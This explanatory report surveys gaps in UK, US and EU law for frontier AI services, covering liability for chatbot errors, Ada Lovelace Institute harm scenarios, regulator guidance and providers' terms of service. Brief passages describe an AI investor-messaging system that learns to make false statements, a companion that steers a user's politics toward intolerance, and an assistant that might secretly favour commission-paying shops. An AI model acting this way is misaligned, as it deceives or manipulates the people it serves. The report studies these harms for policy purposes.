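# Gaps in the regulation of frontier AI services: deployment, supply and consumer protection

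## What a frontier AI service is and which law applies to it

A frontier AI service gives people or businesses access to one of the most capable AI models of its time. They may use the model through a chatbot, an agent (a program that carries out tasks, such as booking a flight, with little supervision), or a programming interface that lets another company's software send requests to the model and receive answers. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, is the best-known example. A business that uses such a model usually has no copy of it, so it pays for access according to use and depends on the seller to keep the service running.

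Lawmakers have written few rules specifically for frontier AI services. A person misled by a chatbot, or a firm whose supplier switches off a model, has to rely mostly on law that predates the technology: contract, negligence, consumer protection and industry-specific rules.

*What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) counted seven frontier models in May 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, and stressed that the list changes with each generation. An earlier paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), defined frontier models by danger instead of rank, as highly capable models that might have abilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. The two definitions mostly cover the same models, but a model could meet one and not the other.

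Legislators tend to identify frontier models by a measurable proxy, the number of computing operations used to train them. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and California and New York set theirs at ten times that. According to figures that Sexton cites, at least 30 models had passed the EU threshold by June 2025, but only a handful had passed the American one. These thresholds classify models rather than services, and Sexton points out that rules for models alone will miss agent products such as OpenAI's Codex, which are systems built around models.

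### From the trained model to the customer

Several companies usually help turn training data into the answer a user reads. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales and recommends reforms, divided this work into seven steps in *AI and the Law* (2025): collecting the data, training the model, designing software around it, fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular task), testing the result, releasing it to users and monitoring it afterwards. A different company may take each step, possibly in a different country, or one company may take nearly all of them. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) starts earlier, with the chip makers and the cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose data centres most developers use.

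The useful legal question is who can change each part of the service. For example, a travel firm might rent a model through a programming interface and build a booking assistant on it. Here, as often happens, the company that trained the model also sells access to it.

| Role | In the booking example | What this party controls |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Owner of the data centre | Whether the computers keep running for a given client |
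| Developer | The AI company, as trainer of the model | Training data, training methods, safety tests before release |
| Provider | The same AI company, as seller of access | Who gets an account and who loses it, price, terms of use, which version of the model runs |
| Deployer | The travel firm | Choice of model, instructions to it, the fare data it can consult, testing, what customers see |
| End user | The customer | The question, and whether to act on the answer |

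No company knows the whole system, since the AI company does not know the travel firm's refund rules and the travel firm does not know what went into the training data. Lawyers and economists often want responsibility to fall on the "least-cost avoider", meaning whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Curl and Rozenshtein apply the idea to deployers, who they think should be responsible for design flaws and foreseeable failures in their own products. That seems right when the assistant misstates a refund rule, because the travel firm has the correct rule on file and can check the assistant's answers against it.

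Responsibility is harder to assign if the provider replaces the model with a newer version and the travel firm's assistant, which had passed every test, starts to misread fare codes. The firm still controls the instructions and the data, but not the model. It could avoid such changes by running an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters so that anyone can run it. No provider could then change the version or close the firm's account, but none would monitor the model for faults either.

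### A wrong answer worth 800 pounds

Suppose a customer asks the booking assistant whether she can cancel a fare for a refund. It says she can, up to a week before departure. She pays 800 pounds, cancels a month ahead, and learns that the fare was never refundable. Who, if anyone, is liable for her loss?

A lawyer would probably start with the customer's contract with the travel firm. She can sue the firm under that contract for breaking a promise, but ordinarily not the developer, which is not a party to it. Whether the assistant's answer counts as one of the firm's promises depends on the terms of sale and on how the firm presented the assistant. The firm's separate contract with the provider determines whether it can recover any of the loss from the provider. According to *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Enyo Law, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group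 that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, expects contracts to remain the main way of dividing such losses.

Where no contract helps, she needs the law of liability, under which courts award compensation after harm has happened. The usual claim is negligence. She would have to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a loss that a reasonable person could have foreseen. The defendant need not be the seller. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held that a maker of ginger beer could owe a duty to a woman who said she had found a snail in the bottle, although she had bought nothing from him. The Law Commission cites the case to show that courts have dealt with long supply chains before, but it concedes that nobody yet knows what duties each company in an AI supply chain owes.

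According to Enyo Law, the Taskforce thinks that a careless user of AI or the maker of a narrow application will often be liable for foreseeable harm, and that the developer of a general-purpose model is less likely to be liable for uses it could not foresee. A developer can foresee that people will use a chatbot to book travel, but it may not foresee that they will rely on it for one firm's refund rules. Her loss is also purely financial, and English courts compensate that in negligence much less readily than they compensate injury. Under product liability, a maker's duty to pay when a defective product causes harm, she would not have to prove carelessness. But in England that duty covers death, injury and damage to private property, not a purely financial loss like hers, and the Taskforce thinks it applies to AI only inside physical goods such as robots.

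Consumer law is more promising. A business must not mislead its customers, whatever its contracts with suppliers, and public authorities can act on the customers' behalf. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and the states enforce the equivalent law against unfair or deceptive practices. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) told British businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplies it. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. They would not repay the customer's 800 pounds, but the CMA adds that offenders may also have to compensate consumers.

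In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information from its website chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and the chatbot replied that passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page of the website ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal member took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for its website, and that customers had no reason to check one page against another. It awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest was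 interest and fees.

The decision supports the customer in the example, but English courts need not follow it. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms without producing them, so a better-prepared airline might have had a stronger defence. It also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it is unclear whether a language model wrote the answer. That hardly affects the reasoning, since the tribunal would have treated a static page the same way.

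Sector rules bind particular industries, and a specialist regulator usually enforces them. They would apply if the assistant had recommended a medicine or an investment, but even then they may be hard to apply to an AI system's conduct. The Law Commission imagines a company whose AI system handles all its messages to investors, learns that false statements sell better, and starts making them. Under the Financial Services Act 2012, such statements are a crime only if the company knew they were false or was reckless about it, which may be hard to show when no employee had read them.

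Other rules require a company to test, document or register something before it may offer a product, as the rules for drug makers do. No such rule applied to the travel firm's dealings with its customer.

The analysis would be different if she had asked a chatbot she subscribes to instead of the travel firm's. The Law Commission describes an agent that plans and books a whole holiday for its user, perhaps negotiating the room with the hotel's own agent. If that agent misreads the fare, the travel firm has not misled anyone. She would have to claim against the chatbot's provider, under terms the provider wrote, and argue that the answer was the provider's own statement. Enyo Law notes that there is no English authority on whether an AI can make a statement on a company's behalf.

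### Gaps in deployment, supply and consumer protection

A governance gap is a harm or decision that no rule covers, or that is covered only by a rule nobody can enforce. The customer with the refund problem probably has a decent claim, but many people would give up 800 pounds rather than pursue it. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and the airline had admitted to "misleading words", but he still waited fifteen months from booking to decision.

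A deployment gap concerns what a company must show before it releases a model or service, and what it must report afterwards. The travel firm can switch on its assistant without showing anyone a test result. The CMA advises firms to test agents before launch, check them regularly and keep a person in the loop, and warns that firms which neglect this may break the law. It does not approve agents in advance. American regulators require reports when medical devices harm patients or autonomous vehicles crash, but Curl and Rozenshtein list similar duties for businesses that deploy AI only as a proposal. They see the main difficulty as defining an "incident" when the same system answers questions about everything. Developers of the underlying models do have some duties to document and report in the EU, California and New York.

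Supply covers who decides on access and the terms on which they grant, refuse, change or withdraw it. Sexton reports that in spring 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their latest models, which were unusually good at both attacking and defending computer systems, to selected organisations so that those organisations could repair security flaws sooner. This may well have been prudent, but it meant that two companies chose who got protection first, and a firm they left out had no obvious place to appeal.

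Governments can restrict supply too. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from an American advocacy group, describes the Trump administration as regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Cloud companies can also cut off a client immediately. Curl and Rozenshtein see that speed as an advantage for regulators, but worry that officials could use it against companies the governing party dislikes. Whatever the cause, the travel firm loses its booking assistant if it loses access to the model.

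A consumer protection gap concerns what companies owe the people who use the service, such as accurate information, reasonable safety, or a remedy when something goes wrong. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Welfare in the Age of Generative AI* draws on a survey of 4,073 American adults from autumn 2025, in which 57% thought existing law inadequate to protect them from the risks of AI in financial services. This is evidence of distrust in one industry, but only weak evidence that the law is inadequate, since few respondents will have known which statutes apply, and Consumer Reports stresses that general statutes on credit and deception still apply.

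Not every gap is a defect. People often suffer losses for which nobody is liable, and the Law Commission argues that this may also be acceptable for some harms from AI. In its view, that depends on what liability is for in the given area and whether leaving the loss with the victim defeats that purpose.

### Why so few rules address these services

American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, by Curl and Rozenshtein's count. These cover many subjects, from deepfakes to biased decision-making software, but comparatively few concern a general-purpose model that a company rents out.

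Frontier AI services are hard to regulate partly because they are so general, while governments mostly organise regulators by industry, with one agency for medical devices and another for securities. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a health chatbot that answers questions about both insurance and treatment, and so may face overlapping or conflicting duties. A product that fits no agency's definition may not be regulated by any of them.

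Consumer protection traditionally works by finding a defective product, warning the public and forcing a repair or recall. Consumer Reports observes that this approach assumes a fairly stable product, a harm that investigators can trace to it, and a risk that buyers can recognise and avoid. But a hosted model can change from one day to the next without the buyer noticing. Internet law has a similar problem. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from most claims over what their users post, on the theory that a website merely carries other people's words. That theory fits chatbots badly because they compose their own answers.

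Politics also affects which rules apply. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required frontier developers to share safety test results with the federal government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) attributes the revocation to concerns that the requirement might slow innovation and give China the lead. Loesel, an analyst at a free-market think tank, sympathises with those concerns and was dismayed that by May 2026 the same administration was considering a government review of models before release.

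Britain has not adopted rules specifically for frontier AI. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek "appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*. It first planned a narrow bill that would have made companies submit large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, to the government's AI Security Institute for evaluation, according to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*. Ministers postponed it. DLA Piper's *UK* (2026) records that the legislative programme of May 2026 contained no AI bill, though it did include a Regulating for Growth Bill with powers to let businesses test new products, including AI, in controlled settings. The government now wants an international agreement before it legislates.

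Voluntary promises from companies made legislation look less urgent. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let a US government centre test their models before release, and Loesel cites that arrangement as a reason not to make review compulsory.

Legislatures also move more slowly than AI companies. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In the same month, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that improved by using more computation on each question after training, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. Training computation, the bill's main criterion, was becoming less reliable before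 the law could have taken effect.

How much each reason explains is debatable, but the political ones probably matter more than the technical ones. The EU legislated despite facing the same general-purpose models and pace of releases.

### Use, development or the company as a whole

A legislature that decides to act must choose what its rules apply to. Use-based regulation applies to what someone does with AI, whatever the model. An example would be a law requiring travel sellers to honour the answers their automated assistants give. It would bind the travel firm regardless of whose model it rents.

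Development regulation applies to training, testing or releasing a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan call such rules "model-based" and use SB 1047 as their example. It would have required developers of covered models to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than 500 million dollars of damage, and to submit plans for testing for and reducing the risk of such harms. A law of this kind binds the company at the top of the supply chain before any travel firm is involved, and the 800 pounds would be far too small a sum for it to cover.

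Entity-based regulation applies to a whole company because of its size or activity. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour this approach for frontier AI, suggest that the rules might apply to a developer once its yearly spending on AI research passes a set amount. The duties could then cover matters not tied to a particular model, such as how the company guards its technical secrets or watches for sabotage by its own staff. They could also cover internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model inside the company, where there may be no customer or release.

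In practice the categories mix, because the test for whom a law covers is separate from what it requires. A statute can select companies by their spending and still require them to test each model, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expressly allow for this.

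## Four everyday harms tested against the law of England and Wales

The customer who lost 800 pounds on a fare had a seller to sue and a loss she could quantify. In December 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body concerned with AI and data, published *The Regulation of Delegation*, which considers how the law would treat harder cases. For the paper, two lawyers at the firm AWO, Alex Lawrence-Archer and Lucie Audibert, assessed whether current law effectively protects people from harms that AI assistants could cause.

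The study covers what the institute calls "Advanced AI Assistants". *Advanced AI Assistants*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, describes these as apps built on general-purpose models that converse fluently, can adapt closely to the user and take on a human-like role, such as therapist, lawyer or friend. This definition includes many frontier AI services, as well as products that deployers build on them.

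The institute wrote four scenarios, chosen because the users were vulnerable or the harm could spread through society. The lawyers then examined the areas of law that might help, including data protection, consumer protection, contract and human rights. They looked for a realistic way for the injured person to get compensation or another remedy, not just a statute that applied. *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025), a summary by one of the institute's researchers, reports that an effective route to a remedy was hard to find in any of the four scenarios.

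### A wellbeing assistant that misses the signs

In the first scenario, a user confides in an app that seems emotionally attuned to her. Her mental health gets worse, but the app does not detect this and never directs her to professional help. She comes to depend on it and withdraws from other people.

The strictest rules that might apply are those for medical devices, but they cover only products that the maker intends for a medical purpose. Smakman thinks an app sold as "wellbeing or emotional support" is unlikely to count as a medical device. Some threshold is sensible, since otherwise the maker of a meditation timer might need clinical evidence. But a company can easily avoid all of these rules through the way it describes its product, even if people use the app much as they would use a therapist.

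That leaves her with general law. In negligence, English courts compensate a recognised psychiatric illness, but not ordinary distress, loneliness or dependence. If she became ill, she would still have to show that the app made a difference, even though she was already unwell and might have ignored a referral. If she paid for the app and a court treated it as a service, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 would entitle her to reasonable care and skill, and the company could not simply exclude that duty in its terms. But nobody has settled what reasonable care and skill requires of a company that provides a wellbeing app.

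### An assistant that shops and invests badly

Another user lets a personal assistant manage his purchases and investments, and it makes choices that are not in his financial interest. He loses money and gradually loses control over his spending.

The same assistant could fall under a specialist regulator for one instruction and under general consumer law alone for the next. A business that manages other people's investments in the UK ordinarily needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and authorised firms owe their customers extensive duties, but a business needs no authorisation to choose a washing machine for someone.

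General consumer law still helps him somewhat. In its March 2026 guidance on AI agents, the CMA gives the example of a deal comparison service that uses an agent to find the cheapest offers. The CMA expects the service to give accurate results and to disclose clearly how much of the market the agent searched and any links with suppliers. An assistant that quietly favoured shops paying it commission would probably break the law.

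His problem is finding out that he has lost money. Suppose the assistant puts him on an energy tariff that costs 60 pounds a year more than the best one available. He is unlikely to notice, because he took on the assistant to avoid comparing tariffs.

### A legal assistant that gets the law wrong

The third assistant belongs to a legal centre, which offers it to people on legal aid who need to draft responses in housing or benefits claims. It gives them incorrect advice, and they lose income or support they were entitled to.

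A solicitor who made the same mistake would answer to a professional regulator and carry insurance. The software has no such regulator, and the law of England and Wales does not generally restrict legal advice to qualified lawyers. The client's best claim is probably against the centre, which took on her case. It may well be the strongest claim in the study, since judges have a good idea of what a careful legal adviser does. But the centre is a deployer that probably has little money and no means of correcting the model.

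A claim against the developer is harder. The client would have to show that the developer fell below the standard of care, the level of caution the law expects from someone in its position. Smakman gives the example of an assistant that "hallucinates", or makes up, a point of law. It is unclear whether a developer that fails to prevent this has been careless, because nobody has defined the standard for such a new product.

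Courts often look to professional standards for guidance, but few exist in this area. Researchers for the Legal Services Board (2026), which oversees the regulation of lawyers in England and Wales, reviewed 234 documents from 70 organisations in eight jurisdictions. They found almost no standards specifically for legal AI tools that consumers use directly, and 58% of the standards they did find were non-binding guidance. The same research gives a reason not to make liability too strict. About 32% of adults with a legal problem get no professional help, and a centre that withdrew its assistant for fear of lawsuits might leave some of its clients without any help.

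### A companion that shifts its user's politics

In the last scenario, someone talks to an AI companion about many things, including politics. The companion reflects a particular ideological position back at them and reinforces it, and over time their views become more intolerant.

He has lost no money, he is not ill, and he may be happy with his new opinions. The Human Rights Act 1998 protects freedom of thought, but it binds public authorities, not ordinary companies. Data protection law treats political opinions as especially sensitive, so he might object to how the company stores and uses a record of his, though that complaint would be about the record, not the persuasion. Smakman concludes that the law offers no clear recourse for influence over someone's opinions.

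It is not obvious that it should. Newspapers and friends also make people more intolerant, and a court would have to decide which changes of mind count as injuries. Smakman replies that the commercial relationship is new: a company can now learn what people believe and influence them at scale through personalised conversation, perhaps to serve hidden interests. This is a decent argument for making companies test for political steering and publish the results, but a weaker one for giving each user a right to damages.

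### What the user would have to prove

Even where a law clearly applies, the user needs evidence. Jake Moffatt won his case against Air Canada with a screenshot, because his complaint was about a single wrong answer. A screenshot is little use to someone who alleges that an assistant overlooked signs of illness for months or kept choosing a more expensive tariff. That user would want to know what instructions the assistant had, how it ranked the options and what the company had found in testing.

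Smakman thinks the UK's data protection law, the UK GDPR, is unlikely to help, because the user can learn how the company processes personal data in general but not how the assistant operated in a specific case. A court can order a defendant to hand over documents, but usually only after the claimant has started a case, and few people would start one over £60.

The user must first realise that something has gone wrong. Companies design these assistants to earn trust, and people who trust an assistant tend to stop checking it. A court may then count that against them, since claimants sometimes have to show that they took reasonable opportunities to limit their loss. The tribunal in Moffatt's case did not hold the customer's failure to check against him, but an English judge might.

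The study's scenarios are invented, and the institute picked them partly because the users were vulnerable. They are a good way to look for weak points in the law, but they cannot show how often people go without redress. The lawyers also had no court rulings on such facts, so they were predicting what judges would do. Judges may resolve some of the uncertainty in favour of users, as they did in the ginger beer case.

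Accounts of the study's conclusion differ. MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025) quotes the phrase "no meaningful protection", while Wiggin quotes "insufficient protection" and an admission that some coverage exists. The milder version is easier to defend. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, reached a similar view in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) after ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions. Its support is useful but not wholly independent, because a UK Parliament transcript lists Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute among the witnesses.

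### The regulators' reply

British regulators say that the law already applies. In its guidance, the CMA treats an AI agent's conduct like an employee's. It tells businesses to disclose that a customer is dealing with AI if this might affect the customer's decisions, and to correct a faulty agent quickly. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out that the guidance is not legally binding, although the consumer statutes behind it are.

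The FCA, the data protection regulator and Ofcom, which regulates communications, have joined the CMA in this position. Together the four form the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents.

Meta launched such an agent, Muse, in the UK soon afterwards, on 24 November. The CMA (2026) responded the same day that consumer law covers it. Meta must therefore give users fair terms and clear information that does not mislead them. A day earlier, the FCA had published its expectations for companies that build agents for financial services. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

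This shows that AI assistants do not operate in a legal vacuum, but it does little to answer the institute's lawyers, who accepted that some law applies and doubted that users could get anything from it. The regulators have doubts too. *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (MLex, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the DRCF warned that agents were outpacing existing oversight and blurring liability, consent and user control. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) sent ministers a joint letter about personal agents, in which it complained that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, *Latest Agentic Score*, 2026).

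The CMA could solve part of the redress problem through enforcement. It can demand documents that a customer would never see. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, it can also decide for itself that a company broke consumer law and order refunds. The man with the expensive tariff would not have to prove anything, or even know that he had lost money.

But the CMA chooses its cases, and it cannot take many. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026), an account by the official who runs this work, reports 20 investigations in the first 18 months of the new powers, or roughly one a month across all kinds of consumer business. The latest six targets include Ryanair and a driving school. Since April 2026 the CMA has ordered more than £2.3 million in redress and imposed more than £11.8 million in fines.

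An assistant that overcharged a million people by £60 each would be an attractive case for the CMA, but an app that missed one user's breakdown would not, unless the company had made misleading claims about what the app could do. The regulators' position therefore changes very little for the wellbeing user. It changes even less for the man with the political companion, because he may have had exactly the product that the company described.

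### Where British policy stands

The government has so far preferred to regulate AI at the point of use, through existing regulators and law. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 regulators have responsibilities related to AI, but none is dedicated to it.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights thinks this approach puts responsibility on the wrong companies. It says large developers are far too free to pass liability to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot risks. The legal centre in the study is one such deployer. The committee adds that regulators have no power to test an AI system before release or to block one that poses unacceptable risks. The government's AI Security Institute examines models only when developers agree.

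In September 2026 the committee therefore called for an AI bill. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), it said the bill should ban some uses of AI and require prior approval for other, high-risk uses. Companies at every stage of the supply chain, including developers, would have to take steps to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights. The committee also wants a single AI regulator. Proposals for a British regulator of frontier models include a narrower version of this body.

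Such a bill would probably help the legal centre's clients, because the developer would owe duties too. It might do little for the shopper, because an expensive energy tariff is unlikely to raise a human rights issue. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations in all, and ministers had two months to respond to them.

Government policy also has a gap related to the third scenario. Loosemore, a specialist in digital public services, knows of no published government position on how public services should deal with agents that act for citizens. If someone asks an agent to file a benefits claim and loses money because it fills in the form wrongly, she cannot look up whether the benefits office will treat the mistake as hers.

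On 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warned of a different danger in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by his office. He said that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham indicated international principles should come before a British AI bill. Independent checks might eventually catch a wellbeing app that overlooks illness, but principles agreed between governments would not by themselves give the app's user anyone to sue.

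## What providers promise their users in their terms of service

Anyone who opens a chatbot account accepts the provider's terms of service, a contract that few users read. Where no specific rule covers a loss, the user's claim depends largely on what the provider promised in that contract, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise American consumers very little.

The table compares OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and the American version of Google's general terms (2026), which also cover its chatbot, Gemini.

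| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 8 October 2025 | 30 July 2026 |
| Accuracy | No warranty; the user must check answers | No warranty; the user should confirm answers independently | No warranty; the user should not rely on it for professional advice |
| Liability cap | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater |
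| Where disputes go | Arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days | Courts in San Francisco | Courts in Santa Clara County, California |
| Class actions allowed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Notice before a service ends | Yes, of no fixed length | Not guaranteed | "Reasonable", except in urgent cases |

Other providers' terms are similar. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines six services from the position of a consumer in the EU: Microsoft's Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat, DeepSeek and the chatbots of the three companies above. It covers 21 documents collected in November 2025. Two readers answered the same 59 questions about each service, and an adjudicator helped them resolve differences. No provider gave any assurance about accuracy, performance or stability. All six reserved the right to change the service without notice and made the user solely responsible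 for the chatbot's output.

That last term is hard to defend because, although the user writes the question, the company chose the training data, wrote the hidden instructions that accompany the question and controls the filters. *Private Ordering, Generative AI and the 'Platformisation Paradigm'*, a 2025 study of 13 providers by Lilian Edwards and colleagues, had already found much the same. According to Pandit and colleagues' summary, the providers left users with the risk of copyright infringement, privacy breaches and illegal content, as if the services were neutral platforms carrying other people's material.

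### How much a subscriber could recover

Suppose an American tenant pays 20 dollars a month for a chatbot and asks it when she must give notice to end her lease. It gives her the wrong date, the lease renews, and she loses 5,000 dollars.

If she has subscribed to ChatGPT for a year, she has paid 240 dollars. Because this is more than 100 dollars, it is the most she can recover under the contract, and it covers just under 5% of her loss. At the same price, she could recover at most 240 dollars from Google and 120 from Anthropic, which counts only six months of fees. Someone who used a free version could recover at most 100 dollars from OpenAI or Anthropic and 200 from Google.

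She would probably get nothing, though. A cap limits what a company pays for breaking its contract, and none of the three companies promised her a correct answer. They also all exclude "consequential" losses, broadly those that arise from the customer's own circumstances. The cost of a renewed lease may well be such a loss.

Users who rely on a chatbot's answer may themselves be breaking the provider's terms. OpenAI forbids using an answer about a person to make decisions with a legal or material effect on that person, including housing decisions. The clause seems aimed at landlords and employers, but read literally it might cover a tenant asking about her own lease. Anthropic bars users from relying on its service for advice about financial products, which would be a problem for anyone who lost money on a fund that its chatbot, Claude, recommended.

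A negligence claim might avoid some of these limits. OpenAI caps its liability "under these Terms", which leaves some room to argue that the cap does not cover negligence. Google does not limit its liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Anthropic's cap expressly includes negligence. Anthropic is also the only one of the three that requires ordinary consumers to indemnify it, which means covering its losses and legal fees from claims connected with their use of the service. If the tenant passed the wrong date on to a neighbour who then sued Anthropic, the company could in principle require her to cover those costs.

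Some cap is defensible, because a company that charges 20 dollars a month cannot insure every customer's lease and might stop answering legal questions if it had to. Anthropic states that it would not offer the service on these terms without the limits. But this does not show that 120 dollars is the right figure, and OpenAI and Google serve European consumers without such a cap.

### Arbitration and class actions

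OpenAI sends most disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a judge. This may not be so bad for a single claimant, because the hearing is normally by video and she may take an individual claim to a small-claims court instead. A customer in Ohio might prefer these options to suing Google in Santa Clara County.

The ban on class actions, in which one claimant sues on behalf of many, is more serious. If a provider wrongly charged a million subscribers 20 dollars each, hardly any of them would sue alone, but lawyers would take a class action worth 20 million dollars. OpenAI's terms allow a weaker alternative, in which each customer still has to file a claim. When 25 or more claimants with the same lawyers file similar claims within 90 days, one arbitrator hears up to 50 of them together.

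The tenant loses little from the ban on class actions, because other users asked different questions and got different answers. Class actions suit harms that affect all subscribers alike, such as a price increase or the removal of a feature they paid for.

### Terms that the law overrides

OpenAI offers a different contract to people in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). In its *Europe Terms of Use* (undated), OpenAI promises "reasonable skill and care", lets customers sue in their local courts and sets no cap on its liability to consumers. Google (2026) also drops the consumer cap in its terms for Denmark, which took effect on the same day as its American terms, and accepts a legal guarantee for as long as it supplies the service. The European terms differ mainly because a contract cannot exclude European consumer law.

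In Britain, that law is the Consumer Rights Act 2015. It requires businesses to provide paid services with reasonable care and skill. Paid digital content, such as software, must be of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described. A business cannot exclude either duty. It can limit its liability for a careless service, but not to less than the customer paid, and the limit must also be fair.

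A British tenant could therefore claim her whole loss from OpenAI. If a court treated the chatbot as a service, she would have to prove that OpenAI had not taken enough care, and the standard of care is as unsettled as it was for the wellbeing app. She would not have to prove carelessness if the court treated the chatbot as digital content, but one wrong answer might not make the product unsatisfactory, because OpenAI warns every customer that answers can be wrong.

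The EU's 2019 directive on digital content and services also protects people who provide personal data instead of paying, so it covers many users of free chatbots. The British rules on digital content mostly require payment in money. The directive lets consumers have a faulty service fixed, pay less for it or cancel. But it leaves damages to national law, so a tenant in Lyon would need French law to recover her 5,000.

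Under a 1993 directive on unfair terms, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. An annex lists terms that may be unfair, including those that limit remedies for inadequate performance, let the seller alter the product without a valid reason or force consumers into certain kinds of arbitration. Pandit and colleagues think the terms of service they read contain several such clauses.

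The strongest example is DeepSeek, whose terms applied only Chinese law wherever the customer lived. In a 2016 case about Amazon, the EU's Court of Justice held that a choice-of-law clause is unfair if it misleads consumers into thinking they have lost the protection of their own country's law. An Irish customer could probably have DeepSeek's clause set aside, but collecting money from a company in China could be harder.

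The study's criticism that no provider assures quality is weaker now, because OpenAI promises skill and care and Google offers a guarantee. Pandit and colleagues report that ChatGPT was among the services whose terms or policies changed after they finished, so OpenAI may have changed its wording. They also left out advertising, which can help determine what a consumer is entitled to expect.

American law protects the tenant much less. Courts can refuse to enforce an "unconscionable" term, one that is grossly one-sided and unfairly imposed. California, whose law governs all three American contracts, does not let a company escape liability for fraud or wilful injury, but an honest mistake about a lease is neither. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrides a state rule against consumer arbitration clauses that ban class actions.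 None of these clauses binds a regulator, which can sue on its own account.

### What happens to the conversations

All three companies train models on consumers' chats unless the user opts out. Even after a user opts out, Anthropic still uses chats that its systems flag for safety review and chats the user rates with a thumbs up or down. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise.

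Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), last updated in October, sets a default retention period of 18 months for chats. Turning off the "Keep activity" setting reduces this to 72 hours and stops most training, but the user loses some connected apps. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

Jennifer King, Kevin Klyman and colleagues studied the privacy policies of six American developers in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025). According to Pandit and colleagues, the study found that developers may be training on health and biometric information that people disclose in chats. Another company may also acquire chats that are stored for a long time, for instance if the provider goes bankrupt.

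Storing chats only briefly can also disadvantage users. With "Keep activity" off, the tenant's chat would not appear in her history, and unless she had copied it, she would have no proof that the chatbot gave her the wrong date.

### The removal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), a programmer who follows new models closely, noted that there was no transition period. Many users found one of the removed models, GPT-4o, warmer than its replacement, and 9to5Mac describes a "huge and immediate backlash". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon agreed to bring GPT-4o back, and on 12 August he announced that all paying users had it again. He promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

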